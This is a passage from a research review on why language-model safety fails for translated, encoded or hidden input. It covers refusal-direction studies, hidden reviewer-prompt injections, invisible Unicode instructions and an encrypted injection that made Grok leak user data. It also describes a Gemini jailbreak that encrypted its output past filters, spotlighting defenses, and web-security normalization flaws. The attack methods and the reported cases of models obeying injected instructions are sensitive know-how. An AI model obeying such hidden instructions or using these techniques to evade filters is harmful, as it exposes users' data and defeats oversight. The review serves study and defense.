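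The clearest case is Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful requests, but strengthening the signal raised the refusal rate only from 4% to 32%. A weak signal alone doesn't explain the remaining failures, unless the fixed amount that the method adds is too small for Amharic. Alternatively, Qwen may have barely understood the requests, as in Dahir's Somali test. Aziz and colleagues recorded only whether each response was a refusal, so a garbled answer would count as a failure to refuse.

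The correction also helped on harmful requests that its designers had not machine-translated. Native speakers had written or edited these requests in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages. Refusal rose from 6% to 68% for Qwen, from 15% to 89% for Gemma and from 16% to 60% for Llama. The classifier missed only about 5% of the requests.

The harmful and harmless requests come from different collections, which weakens the evidence. The harmless ones are everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and they differ from the harmful ones in topic and style as well as in harm. The direction could therefore partly measure topic, and a model may detect that a Khmer sentence is about weapons without detecting that it is a dangerous request.

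### Matched requests

Ifebi and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because they made each harmless request by replacing only the harmful phrases in a harmful one. For each of 18 languages, they trained classifiers on the activations of Llama, Qwen and Aya to tell the two kinds of request apart. For languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Hindi and Turkish, the AUC was at least 0.85 even where attacks often succeeded, which again fits a weak signal. For Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the late layers of all three models, as we would expect if the signal were missing.

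This seems to conflict with the finding by Aziz and colleagues that Yoruba requests remain well separated in Llama and Qwen. The matched requests may explain the difference, since a classifier that relies on topic would do worse on them. Aziz and colleagues also measured different layers, those in the middle of each model.

Ifebi and colleagues also suggest that writing Hindi or Korean in Latin letters destroys the model's representation of harm, and that mixing languages disrupts its identification of the language. However, they measured separation on ordinary translations, so these two explanations rest mainly on the pattern of attack success rates.

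### Is the refusal direction the same in every language?

An English refusal direction can repair a weak signal in another language only if the direction has the same meaning there. Wang, Wang and colleagues argued in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) that it does, at least where a model already refuses reliably. They translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and removed the English direction while models answered. Refusal rates fell sharply in nearly every language. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with models answering around 90% or more of the harmful requests.

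Even if refusal uses the same direction in every language, models still answer some translated harmful requests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean better separation. English had the highest score in every model, but the other languages fit the explanation poorly. In Llama, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 against 0.22), yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Qwen showed the same reversal.

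Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little training data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests.

| Language | Unmodified | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
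| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

The English direction therefore affects all three languages, though adding it restores refusal only partly in Bashkir and Tajik. By contrast, removing the Bashkir direction barely changed compliance in English, which was 5.9%, compared with 4.9% in the unmodified model. It also didn't weaken refusal in Bashkir, where compliance fell to 72.2%. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in English to 33.2% but had no effect on compliance in Tajik.

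Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, but the results are also consistent with a shared mechanism that the model rarely uses in some languages. The method finds a refusal direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests, and in a language where the model answers nearly everything, that comparison has little to do with refusal. Before calculating each direction, Wang and colleagues also discarded harmful requests that the model showed no tendency to refuse, which may leave few requests to average in Bashkir.

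A late signal can't fully explain Ivanova's results. The Bashkir direction was most like the English one at layers 35 to 40, while the English direction worked best at layer 30, so the model may recognize harm in Bashkir too late. But in Tajik the best match came at layers 20 to 25, and the model complied with slightly more harmful requests than in Bashkir. The study covers only one model. Ivanova also checked the machine translations through related languages, not as a native speaker, and was least confident about Bashkir.

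The finding by Oppong and colleagues that requests in four African languages usually keep less than 10% of the English refusal signal suggests a much larger loss. They take the difference between the harmful and harmless means in each language and calculate how far it points along the English direction, as a percentage of the English difference:

retained signal = 100 × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

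The result was negative in several cases. For Amharic in Llama, it was −7.4%, which means that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found clear separation for the same language and model, but they used different requests. They also used layer 10 and a direction from ten languages, while Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 and one from English alone. Someone would have to run both measurements on the same requests to resolve the disagreement.

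Oppong and colleagues interpret their result to mean that the models understand the concepts but fail to connect them to refusal. They base this partly on the finding that literal and culturally adapted versions of a request point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more, where 1 means identical. But they calculated both directions by subtracting the same harmless mean, which makes the two similar whether or not the model recognizes harm. Native speakers also found that the models understood these languages poorly, so the signal may have been lost because the models didn't understand the requests. The researchers also note that splitting Amharic into many small tokens may distort the measurements.

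### From recognizing harm to writing a refusal

Most of the studies so far look at a prompt at a single point. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) followed Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and major Indian languages, from reading a request to writing a refusal. They used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

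In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions of the six languages were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. But the signal was stronger in English, where the distance between the harmful and harmless means was 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages.

In this model, recognizing harm and producing a refusal are distinct steps. The difference between activations from answers that refused and answers that complied grew much larger in the late layers, and it was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction throughout.

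The first step still influences the second. Adding the harmfulness direction once, at layer 10 of 19, made refusal words more likely for about two layers, and then the effect disappeared. When the researchers added it again for every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size achieved about 13%. The intervention worked best early on:

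| Layer where the direction was added | Previously answered harmful requests now refused |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

The two figures for layer 10, 65% and 80%, come from separate runs and give an idea of the uncertainty. The drop after layer 10 suggests that whether the model refuses is largely determined by layer 12. The model had recognized harm before that point, by layer 11, in all six languages, so late recognition doesn't explain why it refuses less in Hindi than in English.

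Kompella and Mahajan suggest that the problem lies in the later layers. In Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. At layer 11, English and each Indian language shared five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm. By the last layer, they shared at most two. Different parts of the model may have to turn the same harm signal into a refusal in each language, and some may do it badly. The evidence is correlational, and the weaker signal outside English could also explain the gap.

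The same study found that one component of the last layer makes refusal less likely. Halving its strength made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had answered, and changed its response to only one of 35 harmless requests. Strengthening the components that make refusal more likely mostly garbled the model's output.

A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also had late components that pushed for and against refusal, and it showed a similar loss of shared experts. That model does not reason before it answers, so it could not be used to test the claim that the refusal builds up as the model writes.

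### What a harmfulness score can prove

A high AUC shows that the activations contain information about harm, but the model may not use it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) gives an extreme example. After further training on harmful answers, three coding models complied with most harmful requests, yet the AUC in their late layers stayed above 0.97. A high AUC is therefore evidence that the signal is present, but it doesn't show that the signal is too weak, since the rest of the model may have stopped responding to it. The experiments that add the direction are stronger evidence because they test whether increasing the signal changes the outcome.

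Scores also depend partly on the words at the position where researchers measure them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) measured harmful requests at the start of the model's answer and found an average score of 2.80. The score fell to 0.22 when the researchers forced the answer to open with an agreeable phrase, a known way to get past refusal. It fell further, to −0.82, when they forced the harmless opening "Here's a fun fact:", so the drop to 0.22 doesn't by itself show that refusal broke down. A low score for an unusual form of text may likewise come from the form rather than from a loss of recognition.

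For translated requests, a weak signal is the best-supported explanation in languages that a model reads moderately well. In the languages it reads worst, a missing signal is at least as plausible, though it may be hard to distinguish from a failure to understand the request. Some failures in Qwen persist after the direction is added, and Sarvam-30B has a separate refusal step. These findings suggest a fifth possibility beyond the original four, in which the signal has normal strength but later layers don't turn it into a refusal.

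### Ciphers and encodings

Very little of this evidence concerns ciphers or encodings. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) measured harmfulness scores for many kinds of jailbreak, most of them from Wei and colleagues, but left out Base64 and ROT13. It found that successful jailbreaks usually lowered the score, although a larger drop did not reliably mean a more successful attack. *TERM* (2026) includes a cipher attack in its diagrams of activations, but these do not show the strength of the refusal signal.

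*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025), a study of guards that read a model's activations, compared Llama-3.3-70B's activations for English sentences with those for the same sentences in 52 other natural languages and 20 artificial forms, including Caesar ciphers, Base64 and hexadecimal. It scored each language or form by taking the average similarity between a sentence and its translated or encoded version, then subtracting the average similarity between sentences that don't match. The scores were much lower for the artificial forms. A classifier trained on the activations distinguished harmful from harmless requests with 86% accuracy in natural languages and 73% in the artificial forms.

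This is consistent with a missing signal, but the study doesn't report which of the 20 forms the model could read. The study may also have measured the signal too early, since a model that deciphers a message letter by letter as it writes need not represent the full meaning by the end of the prompt. A late signal is therefore a more plausible explanation for ciphers than for languages.

An experiment to test this could begin with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both can read homoglyphs, and researchers have already found their harmfulness directions. It would use matched harmful and harmless requests, keeping only those the model can restate correctly. Each request would appear in plain text, in plain text inside the attack template, and in altered characters inside the same template. The second version is necessary because the template alone caused most of Llama's loss of discrimination in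 the homoglyph study. Researchers would calculate the harmfulness direction from plain text and then compare the scores at every layer.

Homoglyphs mostly made these models refuse too much, so explaining why models comply with harmful requests would require a larger open model that can read real ciphers. Researchers should also record the score after each token of that model's answer. The signal is weak if harmful and harmless requests separate before the answer begins but at lower scores than in plain text, and late if they separate only after the model has written part of the deciphered text. Adding the direction at different layers and times, with a random direction for comparison, would show whether a stronger or earlier signal restores refusal without making the model refuse harmless messages in the same cipher.

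## Does resistance to prompt injection hold when the instructions are hidden or encoded?

An injected instruction may be harmless in itself, so checking a text for harm is not enough to stop injections. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to an account. The table compares it with a request that is harmful no matter who makes it.

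| Instruction | Typed by the user | Found in an email the model is summarizing |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer fifty dollars | Carry it out | Don't act on it |
| Explain how to build a weapon | Refuse | Don't act on it |

A guard model that screens only for harmful content would let the transfer through in both cases. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that even a perfectly safe model could obey an injected instruction, because nothing about the instruction looks wrong. Hines and colleagues warn that injections can also happen by accident, without an attacker, when a model acts on an instruction that the writer meant for a human reader.

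Prompt injection is easier to score than refusal in one respect, because researchers can plant an instruction whose effect is simple to check, such as replying with a particular word. They don't need a judge to decide what is harmful. But a model can still look safe only because it didn't understand the instruction, and a test needs the same instruction in plain text for comparison.

It also matters who can't see the hidden text. A person can't see white letters on a white page, but a model given the extracted text receives ordinary English. Invisible characters hide the text from a person and also change the model's input. Strong encryption makes the text unreadable to people, filters and the model until a program decrypts it.

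### Hidden text in papers sent to AI reviewers

In June 2025, people discovered that several scientific papers posted online contained hidden instructions for language models to give a positive review. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of these instructions on GPT-4o five times. The reviews still included negative points, despite the instruction to leave them out. They were positive, but reviews written without the instruction were just as positive, so the test gave no clear evidence that the injection worked.

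Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, ran a much larger test with 12 models and 898 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. They altered a font so that a line at the top of each paper looked to a reader like ordinary text, such as a copyright notice, but a computer extracting the text would get an instruction to write only a positive review. For papers that each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the table shows how often the score rose after the injection.

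| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.0% | 59.2% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.1% | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |

OpenAI's newer models were much more resistant than its older ones. Google's Flash models were no more resistant in the May 2026 version than in the June 2025 version, and the injection raised most of the papers they had scored low to 8 or higher. Some of the increases for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku may be ordinary variation, since a model can score the same paper differently a second time.

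The large drop for GPT-4o mini between the two ICLR years is hard to explain, because the instruction and the rating scale were the same in both. Resistance also depends on the details of the attack. In a separate experiment on the ICLR 2023 papers, Gemini 3 Flash raised the scores of 91% of the low-scoring papers when the instruction was placed at the end, compared with 73% in the main test. Testing a single instruction in a single position therefore can't establish how resistant a model is.

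In all these tests, the model received the instruction in plain English, and the font misled only human readers. The results therefore measure resistance to ordinary injections, and tests of other input forms need this kind of baseline.

### The same instruction in four languages

Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, compared the same hidden instruction in four languages. They took 484 papers accepted by the conference ICML and hid a line of white text on the first page of each, instructing the model to reject the paper and give it a low score. They wrote the line in English and machine-translated it into Japanese, Chinese and Arabic. The reviewer was a Llama 3 model small enough to run on a laptop.

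| Language of the instruction | Average change in score (out of 10) | Papers with a harsher decision |
|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% |

This reverses the usual pattern for refusal, in which small models are least safe in the languages they handle worst. The model followed the English instruction almost every time, so it had no resistance to carry over to Arabic. The Arabic instruction probably failed because the model didn't understand it. The Arabic text changed 37.0% of the decisions, but nearly as many became more lenient (17.2%) as harsher (19.8%). If the model had understood the instruction, the changes should have gone mainly in one direction.

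Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model follows instructions less reliably in Arabic because its training centers on English. They did not check whether the model could read the Arabic line, or whether the line survived extraction from the PDF, which can scramble right-to-left text. A model with better Arabic might lack this protection. The experiment covers only one weak model, so its results may not hold for models that resist the English version.

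Conference organizers have also used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who break the rules by giving papers to a language model. The Transmitter's *scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare ai peer reviews* (2026) reports that the method caught hundreds of reviewers for ICML 2026. Models in everyday use therefore still obey some hidden instructions, but the number caught doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers used a model without being caught.

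### Invisible characters

Unicode includes invisible tag characters that correspond to the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks. Each tag character's code point is a fixed distance above that of the ordinary character. If the model's tokenizer keeps these characters, a message written in them becomes part of the input, although a person sees nothing on the screen.

A message can also be written in binary using two zero-width characters, one for 0 and the other for 1. Each letter or space takes eight of these, so the 12-character message "Reply VIOLET" becomes 96 invisible characters, compared with 12 tag characters.

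*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested both methods on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It used 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a certain wrong answer. Graves counted a response as following the instruction only if it gave that wrong answer and not the correct one. In half of the conditions, the model had a tool for running Python code. Graves collected 8,308 responses, including some to questions with no hidden text.

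| Model | Obeyed without the code tool | Obeyed with the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made a large difference because a model can write a short program to decode the characters. But these averages include many runs in which the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) stated that the question contained a hidden instruction. In some runs, it also explained how to decode it. Without such hints, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time without the tool and at most 11% with it.

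The runs without hints are closer to a real attack, since someone who controls only a web page or an email can't write the system prompt. Graves therefore treats the results with hints as a measure of whether models can decode the text. Those results are weak evidence about whether models follow instructions that lack authority, because the hidden text was in the user's own question rather than in a document, and the developer's instructions had drawn attention to it. A model could reasonably have thought it was supposed to follow the text.

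The models probably rarely obeyed without hints because they hadn't decoded the message, since most of them often obeyed once they had a tool and a hint. The low rates therefore don't prove that the models resist injection. Graves also didn't test the instruction in visible text, so the results don't show whether the models obeyed invisible instructions more or less often than ordinary ones.

The type of character mattered too. With the tool and hints, Claude Opus 4 obeyed every polite instruction in tag characters and 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 obeyed about 70% of the polite zero-width instructions but almost none in tag characters, so a test with only tag characters would have made it look nearly immune. Graves suggests that the companies' tokenizers handle the characters differently, but did not inspect the tokenizers.

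Graves also compared the polite instructions with aggressive ones that told the model to ignore all previous instructions. The aggressive wording lowered obedience from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus 4 and raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison is unfair because the aggressive version always came with full decoding instructions, whereas the polite figures include runs with partial hints or none. The extra hints could account for Sonnet's increase. Opus obeyed the aggressive version less often despite the extra help, which is better evidence that the model has learned to resist that wording.

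Graves cites a 2024 demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger used invisible tag characters to send hidden instructions to Microsoft Copilot and extract data. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible against one version of Copilot, but not how often it succeeds. Graves recommends removing suspicious invisible characters before the text reaches the model.

### The Grok and Gemini case

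*Zero-click Grok data theft*, published by the security company Adversa AI in August 2026, describes an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant, that used strong encryption. According to the company, the researchers set up a web page containing an encrypted message, the means to decrypt it and a request to do so. When a user asked Grok to summarize the page, Grok decrypted the message with its code tool and followed the instructions inside. It sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation to the researchers' server, without warning the user or asking for approval.

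A capable model can often read Base64 directly, but decrypting strongly encrypted text requires running a program. A model with a code tool can therefore read an encrypted message that comes with its key, but an input filter that only classifies text can't.

Adversa AI argues that the code tool also gives the decrypted instructions more authority, because Grok treats the output of a program it has just run as more trustworthy than text from a web page. This is plausible, but the published account includes no comparison with the same instructions in plain text or Base64. Adversa AI acknowledges that whether a weaker encoding would also get past a particular product's filters would have to be tested. It withheld the exact text of the attack for safety, which makes its explanation harder to check, and it sells a product that it says blocks such attacks.

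Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could easily be from about 20% to 60%. The failures came from decryption errors, not from Grok blocking the attack. If that was true of every failure, Grok followed the encrypted instructions every time it decrypted them correctly.

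Adversa AI reported the problem to xAI on June 3. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it didn't answer further messages on August 4 and 10. The attack still worked on August 19, and Ars Technica reported the next day that Grok was still leaking data (*Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, 2026). SpaceX, which acquired xAI in 2026, did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*.

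The same method got past safeguards in Google's Gemini, but in a jailbreak, where the researchers typed the prompt themselves instead of planting it on a page for someone else to open. Gemini decrypted the text and produced dangerous content that its filters normally block. It then encrypted its answer, so an output filter would have received only unreadable text. With a different message, the researchers got Gemini to reveal its system prompt.

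Adversa AI did not report this to Google because Google's program for reporting security flaws excludes jailbreaks. By August, the attack succeeded much less often on Gemini, though the researchers couldn't tell whether Google had changed its filters, the model or both. The Register adds that the data theft wouldn't work on Gemini because its code tool can't reach outside websites. An injection's effect therefore depends on the tools available to the model as well as on whether the model follows the injected instructions.

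### Encoding untrusted text as a defense

An application can also use encoding to protect a model. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft call their approach spotlighting. The application changes the form of all untrusted text before adding it to the prompt, and the system prompt labels any text in that form as data only. The user's request and the developer's instructions stay in plain text, so the difference in form marks where the untrusted text begins and ends.

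They tested three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts special symbols before and after the document.
- **Datamarking** puts a symbol throughout the document, for example in place of every space, so that "Open the blue door" becomes "Open^the^blue^door".
- **Encoding** converts the whole document to a form such as Base64, which the model has to decode as it works.

The researchers generated 1,000 documents with an injected instruction to reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it controlled the whole response. A summary of the document that mentioned the odd instruction counted as a failed attack.

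With no defense, the attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo in roughly 50% to 60% of summaries. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference, and adding delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking the document reduced the rate to 3.1%, and encoding it reduced the rate to zero. When the model answered questions about the document instead, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Because the warning alone did so little, most of the benefit must have come from marking or encoding the text, possibly in combination with the warning.

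Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on four standard language tests, but encoding reduced it severely because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 maintained its accuracy with encoding on most of the tests, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

The attack rates for encoding, however, come from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that has trouble reading a document will also have trouble reading the instruction hidden in it, so some of the improvement may come from the model failing to understand that instruction. To find out how much, researchers would need to report attack success and task accuracy for the same model on the same documents. The models in this study date from 2023, and later ones decode Base64 much better, so they should lose less accuracy. But they will also recover the injected instruction more reliably, and will have to ignore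 it even though they can read it.

An application could also have the model answer separately from different forms of the document, such as a Base64 copy and a plain copy, and compare the answers. This might recover some lost accuracy. But the plain copy would expose the model to the original injection again, so the result would depend on how the application chose between conflicting answers. Processing the document more than once would also take more compute.

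### Attackers who adapt

Hines and colleagues discuss, but did not test, attackers who know about the defense. An attacker who knows the delimiters can include them in the document to make an instruction appear to come after its end. If the application puts its symbol only where there are spaces, an attack written without spaces will contain no symbols. They propose choosing a new random marker for each request and inserting it at random places. The chance of guessing a marker of k characters from a set of N is 1/N^k, which is one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20.

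Some encodings are a poor choice for this purpose. With ROT13, for example, an attacker could write an instruction already in the cipher, and the application's encoding step would turn it into plain English. Base64 is also reversible, although Hines and colleagues recommend it partly because they consider it a one-way transformation. But this attack is much harder with Base64. To make the encoded document contain the word "Open" at the start of a Base64 group, an attacker would need bytes that aren't valid UTF-8 text.

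A secret marker or a suitable encoding only stops an attacker from disguising data as instructions. Even when the model recognizes the injected text as data, it still reads that text, which may lead it to ignore the rule against following instructions in data. Hines and colleagues acknowledge that spotlighting doesn't fully separate data from instructions. They compare the problem to early telephone networks, which carried control signals and voices on the same line, so people could make free calls by imitating the control tones.

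*Lessons from Defending Gemini* tested how well spotlighting works against a determined attacker. The Google researchers gave Gemini 2.0 invented conversations containing a private detail, such as a passport number. An injection succeeded if it made the model send that detail to the attacker through an email or calendar function. Three automated methods wrote injections, tried them on the model and used the results to improve them. When the model had no defense, at least one method in every scenario found an injection that worked on more than 70% of new conversations. A highly effective injection cost less than $10 to produce.

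The researchers then added defenses, including a version of spotlighting that placed marker tokens throughout the retrieved text. This spotlighting helped only marginally, even against injections that the automated methods had developed on the undefended model. Hines and colleagues found a much better result for datamarking, 3.1%, but on different models and tasks. They also used variations on one simple instruction as their attacks, while Google's methods searched for whatever wording worked best.

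The researchers also adapted the attacks by optimizing them against the defended model. The adapted attacks did at least as well as the original ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of eight defenses and three attack methods. They did worse in the other eight, possibly because the defense made it harder to measure whether an attack was getting closer to success.

A warning placed after the retrieved text worked much better against the original attacks than spotlighting did. But the warning was an instruction not to reveal the user's private information, which would also block a user who wanted to send a passport number to an airline. It may therefore have worked partly by forbidding the action no matter who asked for it, rather than by helping the model distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's.

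Google's version of spotlighting marked the text but left it readable, so its result doesn't show how well Base64 encoding would work as a defense. A fair test would be to run the same automated attacks against a current model with Base64-encoded documents, and measure how accurately the model completes the user's task on them.

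## Why does web security normalize input before checking it?

For decades, people have attacked web servers by writing forbidden text in a form that a filter doesn't recognize. The usual defense is to convert the input to one standard form, a step called normalization or canonicalization, and then check the result.

### Checking one string and using another

MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, gives the example of a program that should open only files in the folder safe_dir. The program checks that the path a user asks for begins with "/safe_dir/", and then converts the path to its standard form. The path "/safe_dir/../" passes the check, but ".." means the folder one level up, so the program converts the path to "/", the top folder of the system, and uses it without checking it again.

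Let C be the check and D the conversion that happens later. The faulty program checks C(x) and then uses D(x), although passing the check says nothing reliable about D(x). A correct program computes y = N(x), checks y, and uses y. Here N is a normalization, a function with two properties:

- if x and y are equivalent, then N(x) = N(y);
- N(N(x)) = N(x).

Two inputs are equivalent if the component that finally uses them treats them as the same. For example, the website names "Example.org" and "EXAMPLE.ORG" are equivalent, and converting them to lower case normalizes them. The same change would be wrong for passwords, where capital letters matter.

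Normalization turns equivalent inputs into the same string, so the check needs a rule for only one form of each forbidden string. Normalizing a second time changes nothing, so a later component that repeats the normalization can't alter a string that has passed the check.

### The IIS flaw of 2000

In October 2000, a flaw of this kind became public in versions 4.0 and 5.0 of Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Server (IIS). IIS was supposed to let visitors reach only the files in its web folders. It blocked paths that used "../" to leave those folders, but let them through if the visitor encoded them in a certain way, according to CERT/CC's *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal via extended unicode* (2000).

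The trick depended on how UTF-8 encodes a slash. The slash has code point 47, or 101111 in binary, and UTF-8 encodes it as the single byte 00101111. A two-byte character has the pattern 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx, with room for eleven binary digits. Padding 47 with leading zeros to fill those places gives 11000000 10101111. This is called an overlong form, and it is like writing the number 7 as 007. The UTF-8 standard forbids overlong forms, but IIS read this one as a slash.

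In *IIS %c1%1c remote command execution*, the pseudonymous researcher rain forest puppy (2000) reports trying all 65,535 two-byte combinations on a test server. Two worked, the overlong forms of the slash and the backslash. The researcher concluded that IIS seemed to check the path before decoding it, so an encoded slash could pass the check and then become an ordinary slash in a place where one was forbidden.

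Microsoft (2000) described the cause as a "canonicalization error". A visitor could exploit the error to run programs on the server and add, change or delete data. The attack could reach only the drive that held the web folders, and it had only the permissions of the account that IIS used for anonymous visitors.

Weimer (2000) replied on the same mailing list that IIS also had a poor UTF-8 decoder, since the standard at the time already prohibited overlong forms. Checking the address after decoding would have stopped this attack by finding the slash, and a strict decoder would have stopped it by rejecting the two bytes. Microsoft's patch rejected them by treating the malformed address as invalid. This doesn't harm legitimate users, because valid UTF-8 encodes a slash as one byte.

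*UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003), the current UTF-8 standard, requires decoders to protect against invalid sequences. It also records that a widespread virus used an overlong character to attack web servers in 2001. Microsoft had already released the patch in August 2000, to fix a different flaw.

### Double decoding

Seven months after the first flaw, CERT/CC's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001) described another. This time IIS decoded the file name before checking it, but then decoded it again after the check.

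Web addresses can represent any character as a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits. A space becomes %20, a slash becomes %2F, and the percent sign itself becomes %25. Someone can therefore encode a slash twice, first as %2F and then as %252F.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| The server receives | blue%252Fdoor |
| After one decoding, when the server checks it | blue%2Fdoor |
| After another decoding, when the server uses it | blue/door |

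A check for slashes finds none in the middle row, so decoding the text before checking it is not enough. The program must also not decode it again afterwards.

Applying percent-decoding twice can give a different result from applying it once, so it is not a normalization in the sense defined above. A program could satisfy the definition by decoding repeatedly until nothing changed, but this would damage some legitimate text. For example, a person writing about web addresses may want "%20" to appear on the page, and a browser will send it as "%2520". Repeated decoding would turn it into a space.

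*CWE-174*, the entry on double decoding in MITRE's catalog of software weaknesses, recommends converting input to the application's internal form, checking it there, and never decoding the same input twice. Developers then have to keep track of whether the text each component receives is already decoded. One real case in the entry is a filter that removed slashes from web input but missed double-encoded ones.

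### The full-width apostrophe

Unicode creates a similar problem even when every byte is valid, because it often has several ways to write what a reader would consider the same text. The letter "é", for example, can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent.

The Unicode Consortium defines four normalization forms. All four break characters into parts and put any accents in a fixed order, and two of them then recombine the parts. A program can then test whether two strings are equivalent by comparing them byte by byte. One form, NFC, merges only strings that are different ways of writing the same characters. Another, NFKC, also merges compatibility variants, such as the wide Latin letters and punctuation used alongside Chinese and Japanese text.

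| Text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| "e" and a separate accent | é | é |
| O＇Brien, with a full-width apostrophe | O＇Brien | O'Brien |
| 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 |
| The Cyrillic letter "о" | unchanged | unchanged |

Neither form merges homoglyphs from different alphabets, so the Cyrillic "о" and the Latin "o" stay distinct.

SQL database commands use apostrophes to mark where a piece of text begins and ends. If a careless program puts the name O'Brien between two apostrophes, the database treats the one after the "O" as the end of the name and reads "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can write a command there instead, which is called SQL injection. Suppose a filter rejects any name with an ordinary apostrophe, and a later component applies NFKC. The filter accepts O＇Brien, which has a full-width apostrophe, but NFKC converts that apostrophe to an ordinary one, so the database receives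 O'Brien.

In 2007, security specialists disagreed about whether this mattered. Eaton (2007), in *noise about full-width encoding bypass?*, accepted that a full-width apostrophe would get past a scanner that looked only for the ordinary one, but thought the attack mostly harmless. That would be true if every later component left the character unchanged. Shulman (2007), chief technology officer of the security company Imperva, replied that Imperva had tested the technique against the IIS web server and that it worked because IIS converted the character to an ordinary apostrophe. Someone looking only at the filter and the database would have missed this conversion.

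### The rule in coding standards

Secure-coding standards put normalization before the check. *IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them*, from CMU SEI's CERT coding standard for Java, gives the example of a filter for angle brackets, which mark commands in web pages. If the filter runs first, small variants of the brackets pass it, and Unicode's NFKC normalization then turns them into ordinary brackets. The corrected program normalizes before it filters. The Open Source Security Foundation's *pyscg-0044* gives the same rule for Python, with an example of characters that NFKC turns into the dots and slashes of a file path.

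In the corrected examples, CMU SEI's program replaces the original string with the normalized one, and MITRE's returns the normalized path. But OpenSSF's program normalizes a copy, searches it and reports whether it found an attack. If an application then used the original string, its safety would still depend on how later components read that string.

OpenSSF also warns against deleting characters after a check, because this can make a harmless string dangerous. For example, a filter may ignore a web-page command that has a Chinese character inside its brackets, and a later step that deletes foreign characters would then restore the command. OpenSSF recommends checking input against a list of what to allow instead of a list of what to block, since a list of dangerous inputs is never complete.

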